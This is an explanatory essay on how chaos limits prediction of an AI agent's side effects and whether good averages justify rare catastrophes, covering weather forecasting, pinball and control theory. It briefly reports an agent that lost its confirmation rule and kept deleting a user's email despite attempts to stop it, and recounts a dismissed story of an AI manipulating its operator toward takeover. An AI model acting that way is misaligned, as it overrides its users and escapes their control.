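# Unforeseeable effects of an agent's actions in chaotic environments, and whether good average results make rare catastrophes acceptable

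## Agents, side effects and the two questions

In artificial intelligence research and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to pursue a goal. Chess programs are agents, and so are programs that answer email, write software or order stock for a warehouse. The actions an agent takes for its task also change other things, and in many environments small changes grow. An email that arrives a minute later may change who catches which train. A slight disturbance of the air may change where a storm forms weeks later. Scientists call an environment chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, and an agent that acts in such an environment will cause many effects that it did not predict.

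The first question is how much an agent can foresee of what its actions will cause. The second is whether the agent may still act because its results are good on average, even if nobody can foresee some catastrophes case by case. An agent that could foresee each catastrophe could avoid the few actions that lead to one, and nobody would have to ask whether a good average makes up for them. When nobody can foresee the catastrophes, the people who deploy the agent must judge it by statistics on how often things go wrong and how badly.

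### Agents, policies and open-ended agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that adapts to complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Such an agent may create files, do things on the web or hand work to other agents.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual mathematical model, applied to agents that move around a small board. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. The environment then moves to a new state. For each state and action, the model gives a probability distribution, which lists the possible next states and the probability of each. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in every state it might meet.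 People who ask whether an agent is acceptable are usually asking about its policy, because the policy determines what the agent will do even in situations nobody has seen yet.

On these boards the agent has four actions (left, right, up, down) and at most 100 steps. Nobody fixes the range of an open-ended agent's tasks, methods and products in advance. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, borrow a more precise definition from Hughes and colleagues' *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), under which a system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. Suppose an observer studies everything the system has made up to some date and then stops learning. Novelty means that every later product is eventually followed by one that this observer finds harder to predict.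 Learnability means that an observer who keeps studying will predict a given future product better than the one who stopped.

Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended systems are unpredictable by nature, and that a safety check on today's products is poor evidence about later ones. This is true for an observer who has stopped watching the system, but the same definition implies that one who keeps watching will get somewhat better at predicting it. It therefore seems to support repeated checking more than despair about foresight. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) list chaos and "Nth-order effects" (effects of effects of effects) among the reasons why nobody may be able to predict the results of a small change to an open-ended search. They also allow that the search may have higher-level regularities that people can predict and use. Their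 ecological examples are mixed. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but an attempt to raise honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve.

Few agents today are fully open-ended. Sheth and colleagues place current agents, with their memory and tools, along a continuum of open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* says that the danger grows once open-ended systems act directly in an environment.

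### Side effects

A side effect is a change an agent causes that is not part of its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the research problem its name, listing "avoiding negative side effects" first among five problems. In the paper's example, a robot must move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because breaking the vase doesn't change the reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage many other things in the room, such as the electrical sockets and the walls, and no designer will think of them all.

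This problem arises from a gap between what the designer rewards and what the designer wants. Leike and colleagues designed a puzzle that shows this gap. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box blocks the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box to a place from which it can never be moved back, while a longer route keeps the box movable. The reward does not penalize the agent for getting the box stuck, but a second score, which the agent never sees, subtracts 5 or 10 points for it.

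The puzzle is specifically about irreversible harm, which ordinary software agents can cause. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools made for AI agents, traces incidents to agents with tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails, running code and modifying databases.

Side effects can be expected. For example, a doctor may prescribe a drug knowing that it causes nausea. An effect is unforeseen if neither the agent nor its makers predicted it, and unforeseeable if they could not have predicted it with any information they could obtain. Many of the effects that agents cause by accident are unforeseen but could have been predicted.

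### Chance, ignorance, chaos and poor checking

When an agent causes something that nobody predicted, the reason may be chance, ignorance, chaos or a failure to check. These look much alike from the outside but call for different responses.

Chance in the strict sense belongs to the process itself. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that, in standard quantum mechanics, no further information would tell anyone when a particular radioactive atom will decay. They contrast this with a die, whose roll someone with enough microscopic detail could predict. People call the die random because their description leaves out that detail. This is ignorance, since the facts determine the outcome but the observer doesn't know them. The probabilities in the standard model of an agent do not distinguish chance from ignorance. A probability of one in six may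 represent an inherently random process or the designer's incomplete knowledge.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), chaotic behaviour is always deterministic, which means that the same starting state always leads to the same history. Prediction still fails, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly and the error grows exponentially. Poincaré (1908) described this effect in *Chance*, before the word "chaos" had this meaning. A cone balanced on its point will fall, and a breath of air determines which way. Similarly, a difference of a tenth of a degree at some point in the atmosphere can change which district a cyclone strikes. So chaos, too, leaves people ignorant of facts that settle the outcome, but in this case no instrument can measure those facts precisely enough.

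Poor checking is a much more ordinary problem. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding assistants built on large language models (LLMs), reports a case in which an assistant added a new software library to a program without checking that the library was compatible with the system, and the program crashed. A trial run would very likely have revealed the fault, which was neither random nor chaotic. The study also counts 48 incidents of financial loss, mostly because assistants reserved more computing resources than the job needed.

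Real cases are not always so easy to classify. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent working on a user's inbox that had been instructed to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, a routine that condenses the memory dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages while the user tried and failed to stop it remotely. Sheth and colleagues offer this as an example of a violation that is difficult to predict. But the deletions, though unforeseen, were arguably foreseeable, because anyone who knew about the condensing routine could have filled the memory in a trial run and checked whether the instruction survived.

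Whether an effect counts as unforeseeable therefore depends largely on what information was attainable. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a small mathematical example. A hidden quantity has two equally likely values. Data from the situations in which a system normally works carry no information about it, so the uncertainty stays at one full bit however much of that data anyone collects. A single observation from a different situation reveals the value. Whether an uncertainty can be reduced thus depends on which observations people can make, as well as on what they are uncertain about. Likewise, an agent might complete a million routine tasks without showing any sign of a failure that one well-chosen test would expose. An effect is unforeseeable only if no feasible test, measurement or calculation would have revealed it in time, because a looser definition would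 let makers excuse effects they never looked for.

### From single cases to averages

People who cannot foresee single cases may still know a lot about many cases together. Poincaré gives the example of a life insurance manager who does not know when any client will die, but relies on the calculation of probabilities and pays dividends every year. Suppose that, after the clients have signed, an indiscreet doctor tells the manager how long each is likely to live. The dividends would stay the same, so they never depended on the manager's ignorance.

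Sensitivity to small causes can even produce this kind of regularity. Poincaré imagines a needle that spins over a dial with a hundred sections, alternately red and black. Changing the push by one part in a thousand is enough to move the needle from a red section to the black one beside it, so nobody can predict a single spin. But each section corresponds to a very narrow range of pushes. If the probability of a push varies smoothly with its strength, neighbouring ranges have nearly the same probability. Every red section is then about as likely as the black one next to it, so red comes up about half the time, regardless of who pushes the needle.

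According to Poincaré, some things that people fail to predict do not behave like the needle, and the calculation of probabilities can't help with those until someone discovers the laws that govern them. An insurer has long tables of deaths to work from, but the makers of an agent may not know its rare failures that well.

The relevant average in these arguments is the expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme end. A catastrophe here means an outcome in the bad tail whose harm is thousands of times as large as the gain from an ordinary success. Some catastrophes also cause ruin, a loss after which the agent or the people it affects cannot continue or recover.

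Under average-case acceptability, an agent passes if its expected or average results are good enough, however bad its worst cases. Other standards are based on the worst cases themselves, for example through conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases. Bengio and colleagues find that existing techniques can lower the failure rates of AI systems, but that none yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require. The choice between standards therefore matters in practice, because anyone who deploys an agent in such a domain accepts some rate of failure, even if they have not stated the rate or the standard they are using.

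### A running example

Take an agent that does one kind of task over and over. Each task yields +1, except that with probability 1 in 10,000 it yields −5,000 instead. The unit might be an hour of somebody's work or a hundred dollars. The expected value of a task is

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−5,000) = 0.9999 − 0.5 = 0.4999,

or about +0.5, although no single task ever yields half a unit. In a run of 10,000 tasks with exactly one catastrophe, the agent gains 9,999, loses 5,000 and ends 4,999 ahead.

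The rare outcome strongly affects this mean. Without it, the mean would be +1. If its probability were roughly doubled, to 1 in 5,001, the mean would be exactly zero. Someone who watches the agent do 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing only gains.

The numbers don't show why the catastrophe happens, but the reason matters. Suppose a check could identify the bad tasks beforehand, so that the agent skips them and gets 0 instead of −5,000. If the check lowers the result of every task by c, the mean becomes 0.9999 − c, which is better than 0.4999 whenever c is below 0.5. Omitting such a check would then be a mistake even if only the average mattered. If chance or chaos hides the bad tasks, no such check exists, and people must decide whether to accept an agent with a mean of about +0.5 and a catastrophe in one task in 10,000. Later sections examine whether that agent is acceptable.

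## How chaos limits prediction

How far ahead forecasters can predict a chaotic system depends on how small the initial error is and how fast small errors grow. In simple chaotic systems, they can always predict further ahead by measuring more precisely, but they gain very little time for the effort. In turbulent fluids such as the atmosphere, there may be a limit to how far ahead they can predict, however precisely they measure.

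### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon

Take two copies of a system that start almost alike, and let δ₀ be the difference between them at the start. The system shows sensitive dependence if this difference grows, on average, as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

with λ greater than zero. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the exact definition. Take (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀), let δ₀ shrink to zero, and only then let t grow without limit. The order matters, because a difference of any fixed size eventually becomes as large as the system allows and stops growing. The average growth rate over infinite time would then be zero.

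Now let one copy be the world and the other a forecast of it. The starting difference δ₀ is the measurement error, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δ₀ e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states, T is the prediction horizon, after which the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run statistics.

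Precision enters this formula only through a logarithm. Making δ₀ ten times smaller adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon, and it adds the same amount however good the measurement already was. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that errors in large weather models doubled every two to four days. If they double every three days, λ is about 0.23 per day, and a tenfold gain in precision adds about ten days. A hundredfold gain adds twenty. (This assumes that very small errors grow no faster than larger ones, which is false for the real atmosphere.)

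The formula is exact only while the error is tiny compared with the range over which the system moves, so it gives a rough figure for the full horizon. λ is also an average. Errors grow faster from some starting states than from others, so some days are easier to forecast from. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with a system of three equations that Lorenz published in 1963. From some starting states, a small ring of uncertainty doesn't grow at all for a while. From others, it soon spreads so far that nobody can tell which half of the system's range the state will be in.

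### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked through a simple case for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Three disks of radius R sit in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the shortest distance between any two of them is L. A ball moves at constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. The player wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible. The game has no randomness, and anyone with perfect measurements could draw the ball's path with a straightedge and compass.

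Suppose the ball approaches a disk slightly off centre. Let b be the distance between its path and a parallel line through the disk's centre. The ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from that line, where b = R sin θ. It bounces off at the same angle at which it came in, so it leaves along a line at 2θ to its old path.

A second ball follows a parallel path that differs by a tiny distance db. Since db = R cos θ dθ, it strikes the disk at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the two outgoing paths diverge by 2dθ. The balls travel at least a distance L before they reach the next disk, so by then they are at least 2L dθ apart:

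new error ≥ (2L/R) × db/cos θ ≥ (2L/R) × db.

The last step holds because cos θ is never greater than 1. With disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After N bounces, it is at least 5ᴺ times its original size.

An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, since 5¹² is about 244 million. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it. The horizon formula gives nearly the same answer. With λ equal to ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce, the error takes 11.9 bounces to grow from an atom's width to 2 cm.

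A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict roughly 3.3 bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds ln(10⁶)/ln 5, or about 8.6 bounces, for a total of 11.9.

Atomic precision is better understood as an engineering limit, since the ball and the disks have surfaces made of vibrating atoms. AI Impacts treats it as a limit in principle, for a player of any intelligence, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. This seems too strict, because for a steel ball of about 80 grams, the uncertainty principle alone would allow the position error to shrink to roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m before the uncertainty in velocity became the bigger problem. The correction makes little practical difference, though, since precision ten million times finer than an atom would only move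 the horizon from about 12 bounces to about 22.

### The real butterfly effect

A pinball player who measures more precisely can predict further ahead, but Lorenz (1969) proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that this is not true of some fluids. Two states of such a fluid that differ by a small error will, within a finite time, differ as much as two states picked at random, and making the error smaller does not lengthen that time. The fluid obeys deterministic laws, yet no observer could distinguish it from one that doesn't. Palmer et al. (2014) named this "the real butterfly effect", in a paper with that title, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitive dependence.

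The effect arises because fluids move on many scales at once. A cyclone about 1,000 km across contains clouds, which contain small eddies. Palmer recounts that Lorenz, in his 1972 "butterfly" talk, noted that errors in a cyclone's position and strength double roughly every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. The equations of fluid motion link all these scales, so an error in the eddies spoils the forecast of the clouds and then that of the cyclone.

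Palmer gives a simple calculation. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform, which introduces errors at the scale of a box even if the observations are perfect. Suppose that such a model makes good forecasts for 7 days, and that a bigger computer then lets forecasters halve the width of the boxes. If errors at the newly resolved scale grow twice as fast as those at the old one, the improvement adds only half of 7 days. The next halving adds half as much again. Even with infinitely small boxes, the horizon would be

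7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days.

The factor of one half is only illustrative. Valadão and colleagues present Lilly's version, which uses the standard theory of turbulence. In that theory, an eddy's turnover time (roughly the time it takes to go round once) is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. An error at one scale takes about one turnover to spoil the forecast at the next scale up. Halving the scale multiplies the turnover time by about 0.63, and the sum 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … comes to about 2.7. The horizon is therefore a few turnover times of the largest eddies, however small the scale at which the error began. This depends on small eddies turning over faster than large ones. If eddies of all sizes took equally long, each halving of the error's initial scale would extend the horizon by the same amount, and the horizon would have no upper limit.

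The contrast with ordinary chaos is clearest when the growth rate depends on the size of the error. In turbulence, an error of size δ in the wind speed grows at a rate of about ε/δ², where ε is the rate at which energy enters the flow, so smaller errors grow faster. Then dδ/dt = ε/δ, which means that δ² increases at the constant rate 2ε, and the error reaches Δ after

T ≈ (Δ² − δ₀²)/(2ε).

As δ₀ shrinks to zero, T approaches Δ²/(2ε) and stops there.

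| Initial error, as a share of the tolerated error | Horizon in simple chaos, in units of 1/λ | Horizon in turbulence, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 99% |
| 1/100 | 4.6 | 99.99% |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9999% |

In a real fluid, viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, and below their scale errors do grow at a fixed rate λ. The logarithmic formula then applies, and better precision can in principle extend the horizon without limit. But λ is so large that the gains are tiny. Valadão and colleagues consider air turbulence with winds of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across. By their formulas, errors below about 6 cm per second would grow by a factor of e roughly every three thousandths of a second, and a tenfold gain in precision would extend the forecast by about seven thousandths of a second. Valadão and colleagues conclude that the Lyapunov exponent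 is irrelevant to practical weather forecasting.

Even with far better measurements, the random motion of molecules would still limit prediction. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) reports simulations suggesting that this noise affects the largest eddies within about the time they take to turn over once. After that, only statistical predictions are possible.

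The mechanism is well supported, but much of the support comes from simplified models. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid motion, the Navier–Stokes equations, strictly have a finite horizon. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) notes that nobody had tested the effect in the full three-dimensional equations, even numerically. Valadão and colleagues confirmed the growth law in a shell model, which keeps the many scales of turbulence but has no spatial structure.

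Physicists also disagree about the effects of real butterflies. In a letter published in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, three critics of Palmer's article conclude that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because its motions are so small that friction between molecules absorbs them. In a model by Valadão and colleagues, viscosity at first shrinks a very small disturbance, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, but whatever remains later grows exponentially. When the model includes molecular noise, the disturbance may shrink until nobody could distinguish it from the noise.

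Most things that agents do are too large in scale for this exception to apply. According to Valadão and colleagues' formulas, viscosity dominates in such turbulence only below a fraction of a millimetre, and a delivery van or a cooling fan stirs the air on scales thousands of times larger. An agent that sends a van out five minutes late will very probably change which storms form some weeks later, but nobody can say how, or whether the change will be for the better.

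### The dispute over the atmosphere

Meteorologists have long estimated that daily weather can be predicted about two weeks ahead. Lorenz argued in 1975 that errors at small scales would reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they would cause errors of about one degree and one metre per second at large scales. These would then double every three days, as errors present from the start would. This put an absolute limit of "a few weeks" on prediction.

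Later simulations showed how tiny errors grow. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages of this growth. The errors first grow very rapidly where warm, moist air rises and forms clouds, so that within 6 to 12 hours the forecast clouds bear no relation to the real ones. They then spread outwards in waves and reach the scale of weather systems. They keep growing at that scale until, after about two weeks, forecasters can no longer predict even the largest weather patterns on the planet.

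Today's forecasts skip the first two stages because their large-scale starting errors are already big. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main source of error only once starting errors fell to about 10% of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly found that large-scale errors, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts. So better measurements can still improve forecasts considerably, whether or not there is a limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted.

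In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a neural network that takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It can produce a forecast of any length by repeatedly taking its own output as input. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast from a past date, compared it with a record of the weather that followed, and calculated how each number in the starting state contributed to the error. They then adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process many times. They began with the first two days of weather and extended the period by three days at a time.

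They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. For 61 of the starting times, they continued the adjustment to 32 days with higher numerical precision. The correlation between these forecasts and the real weather remained statistically significant to 33 days and above the usual threshold for practical usefulness until day 27.5.

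This is an existence proof that GraphCast can track the real atmosphere for about a month from some starting states. It does not give anyone a usable forecast, because Vonich and Hakim found those states by using the weather they were supposed to predict. Similarly, some launch positions on the pinball board would keep the ball bouncing between the disks a hundred times, but a player has no way to identify one and hit it. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future research whether anyone can find such starting states in real time.

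It is also unclear whether the adjustments brought the starting state closer to the truth or compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different neural network, Pangu-Weather, the day-four error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again with knowledge of the outcome, and the improvement was similar. So the 86% isn't a reliable measure of how much forecasters would gain from knowing the true state of the air.

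Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state would lead to a skilful forecast of the real atmosphere beyond that time. Such states exist, so small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. GraphCast is chaotic, and small errors in it eventually double about once a day, but they do not show the explosive early growth of the real butterfly effect. If Vonich and Hakim are right, the lack of this growth need not be a defect in GraphCast.

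Other researchers have found the same gap in other AI weather models. Selz and Craig started six of them from nearly identical states, with differences a thousand times smaller than today's measurement errors, and compared them with a conventional physics-based model. In some of the AI models, the differences did not grow rapidly at first. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on which type of processor ran the program. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales over time, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales. The study used only one starting date, which limits how far its result generalizes.

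In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute both the missing butterfly effect and the surprising accuracy of these models to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast motions or some of the variables. A network trained on such data can learn the average influence of the small scales on the large ones without learning the rapid growth of small-scale errors.

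They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that couples 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, to 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same design and training objective, varying only how much of the system the training data covered. The network with the coarsest data was trained only on the slow variables, sampled every ten solver steps. It forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Its Lyapunov exponent for errors in the slow variables, which measures how fast small errors grow, was about eight times smaller than the true system's. The network trained on complete data showed rapid growth of small errors, much like the real equations, but its forecasts were about seven times worse than the coarse network's.

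Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the time step shrank from 24 hours to 1 hour, small errors began to grow much as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts stayed skilful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

The Lorenz 96 result is the stronger of the two, because the networks differed only in their data. The hourly Pangu-Weather network must run 24 times to cover a day, and each run adds error. Selz and Craig note that its designers intended the shorter steps only to fill gaps between longer ones. The fall to 2.0 days may therefore partly reflect accumulated error rather than more realistic chaos. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the new growth only "butterfly-like", and note that the hourly network produces small-scale variation that is barely present in the real data.

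They also trained networks to simulate the weather backwards in time. For a system with friction, this should be practically impossible, because small errors grow very rapidly when time is reversed. Yet one such network reconstructed past weather with useful skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts by the matching forward network. These networks seem to represent a smoother and more reversible atmosphere than the real one.

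This weakens the case for a much longer horizon. GraphCast lacks the mechanism that is supposed to impose the two-week limit, so its accuracy over a month is not strong evidence that the real atmosphere lacks it too. The result is still some evidence, because GraphCast tracked the real weather and not a simulation, but the adjustments used hindsight and may have compensated for errors in the network as much as errors in the starting state. Two weeks is probably still the best single estimate for daily weather, though the limit may well be longer. Physics-based simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite give about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Even if the horizon were a month, nearly all of the later weather would be unforeseeable, and so would the effects of an agent's actions on it.

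### What stays predictable

Beyond the prediction horizon, people can still predict anything that does not depend on the system's exact state. Conserved quantities are the simplest example. The ball on the ideal pinball board moves at constant speed, so a player still knows its speed and energy exactly after a thousand bounces, but cannot predict where it will be.

Long-run statistics also remain predictable. A given day in Paris next July will almost certainly be warmer than a given day in January, even though nobody can forecast its temperature. Lorenz separates the weather into a periodic part, such as the daily and yearly cycles, which stays highly predictable, and a non-periodic part, whose predictability falls to zero over time. *Beyond chaos* (2025) concludes that the proper goal in classical physics, as in quantum physics, is to forecast the probabilities of many possible futures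 instead of one certain future.

Forecasters estimate a storm's probability by running a model many times, typically 50, from slightly different starting states and counting the share of runs in which the storm appears. Palmer describes how relief agencies use these estimates. They choose a threshold in advance by weighing costs against benefits, and send food, medicine and shelter before an extreme event if its estimated probability passes the threshold. In the past they usually waited until the disaster had happened. Sending aid early can be a good decision even though some of the storms never arrive.

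Slowly changing parts of a system make longer forecasts possible. Sea surface temperature changes much more slowly than the air above it and influences which weather is likely. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, reported in 2015 that it could predict monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, months ahead. It could also predict the amount of tropical storm activity in a whole ocean basin that far ahead, but not individual storms.

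Finally, a large cause can shift the statistics so far that small differences no longer matter. Lorenz distinguishes predicting the order in which events will happen from predicting how the statistics would change if some condition changed, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes modern climate projection as estimating how greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use change the statistics, rather than predicting the weather on a particular day decades ahead. An agent changes every later storm in a region whether it cuts down a forest or sends an email. But cutting down the forest may also make the region predictably hotter or drier, whereas the email only replaces one unpredictable sequence of storms with another that has the same statistics.

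Such shifts can be hard to detect. Lorenz points out that the weather under one sea temperature pattern varies far more than the average differs between patterns, so a small sample may show no difference, or one in the wrong direction. People may need many cases, or a good model, to detect a real average effect.

Small causes can also affect long-run statistics. Lorenz describes systems that have two or more possible climates, where chance may decide which one lasts forever, and others that stay in one climate for a long time before switching to another. In 1975 he did not know which description fitted the Earth, but suggested that ice ages and the warm periods between them might be an example of such switching. Data from one climate may be a poor guide to another. Similarly, people can rely on the running example's rate of one catastrophe in 10,000 tasks only while the agent and its surroundings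 stay in the regime where they measured it.

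## What a more capable agent could foresee or steer

The limits on predicting chaotic systems come from physics, so they apply to any agent, however intelligent. Two researchers at AI Impacts have argued from this that extra intelligence is less useful than people tend to assume. They are right about prediction but give too little weight to control. An agent that keeps measuring and correcting a chaotic system can hold it near a chosen state long after any forecast would have failed. However, this only protects what the agent measures, and most of its side effects affect things it doesn't measure.

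### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, imagine an agent with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Chaotic systems amplify small uncertainties, and no agent can remove all of these. Beyond some horizon, no agent can reliably predict what such a system will do.
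2. Agents plan on the basis of predictions.
3. So wherever results depend on chaotic systems, intelligence brings diminishing returns.

Heninger and Johnson support the first premise by listing uncertainties that more thinking cannot remove, such as measurement error, thermal and quantum noise, and the limited conditions under which people have tested each theory. They accept that an agent can often still predict the statistics, unless these also depend on the starting state or drift unpredictably.

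AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates the second premise with three games. In tic-tac-toe, almost every child learns to force a draw, so a more intelligent player gains nothing. In chess, computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no player of any intelligence can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it comes back.

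Heninger and Johnson call one kind of story that circulates among people who worry about AI ridiculous. In the story, an AI confined to a computer makes a remark that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events, incomprehensible to humans, that ends with the AI controlling factories able to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson object that some event in the chain will depend on something nobody can predict. This seems right for a plan that relies on a single remark and no later intervention, but they also say that few people's concerns about AI rest on such plans.

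Heninger and Johnson are similarly cautious about a 2022 argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones. Barak and Edelman cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Heninger and Johnson reply that good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are hard to find, so great skill may still help, though each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit. Barak and Edelman had concluded that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI, which Heninger and Johnson think is unlikely.

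### Brains and societies

The argument would matter most if people were chaotic, since most agents have to deal with people. Heninger and Johnson's *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) reviews the evidence and finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at almost every scale.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the retina. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina's neurons respond to each flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15 it becomes chaotic, and people say that the light flickers. This repeated doubling of the response's period is a well-known way for simple systems to become chaotic.

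The evidence on whole brains is weaker. Electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, but researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise. In societies, traffic can flow chaotically, and some studies report chaos in financial markets. Heninger and Johnson doubt the market studies because traders who find a pattern exploit it until it disappears, which would make markets hard to predict even without chaos.

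Heninger and Johnson infer from the speed at which errors grow in neurons that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. This may be true of the firing of individual neurons, but it is poor evidence about behaviour. Forecasts of a person's overall behaviour, like forecasts of large-scale weather, may stay accurate long after the smallest errors have grown. For example, people routinely keep appointments they made months earlier. Heninger and Johnson agree that some behaviour is predictable long in advance, and claim only that some aspects of it are not. Nobody has shown which human decisions can be predicted that far ahead.

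### Planning without long forecasts

A common objection to this argument is that humans can't predict the weather a month ahead, yet they build cities and fly to the moon. If chaos doesn't prevent this, it is unclear why it should stop a more capable agent from doing much more.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) explains how some people still become much better at pinball than others. Experts catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They keep the ball out of the parts of the table where it moves chaotically.

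This explains the skill of experts, but it also implies that the calculation that a ball becomes unpredictable after 12 bounces sets no limit on their scores. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reviewer cites the claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to go on. Another comment gives a simple counterexample to the second premise, in which an agent has one action that leads into a completely chaotic environment and another that earns the highest possible reward. The best policy is always to take the second action, which requires no knowledge of the chaos.

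An agent that cannot avoid an unstable system can sometimes stabilize it. A rod balanced upright on a pivot normally falls over, but a motor can keep it up, without measurements or forecasts, by vibrating the pivot fast enough. In experimental fusion reactors, simple but very fast control systems continually correct hot plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. One commenter concludes that speed, accurate prediction and force can substitute for one another. An agent that reacts quickly enough can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions.

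### How to control a chaotic system

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that shows that controlling a chaotic system may need little force or foresight. A chaotic system has many repeating patterns, called unstable periodic orbits. It would follow one forever if it started exactly on it, but any small error drives it away. The controller waits until the system passes close to a chosen orbit, then keeps it there with small adjustments.

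The logistic map, a standard one-line example of chaos, makes the arithmetic easy. The state x is a number between 0 and 1, and each value determines the next:

next x = r x(1 − x), with r = 4.

Small errors double at each step on average. If x is exactly 0.75, the next value is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, so x never changes. But if x is off by a small amount d, the next value is off by about −2d, and the one after by about 4d.

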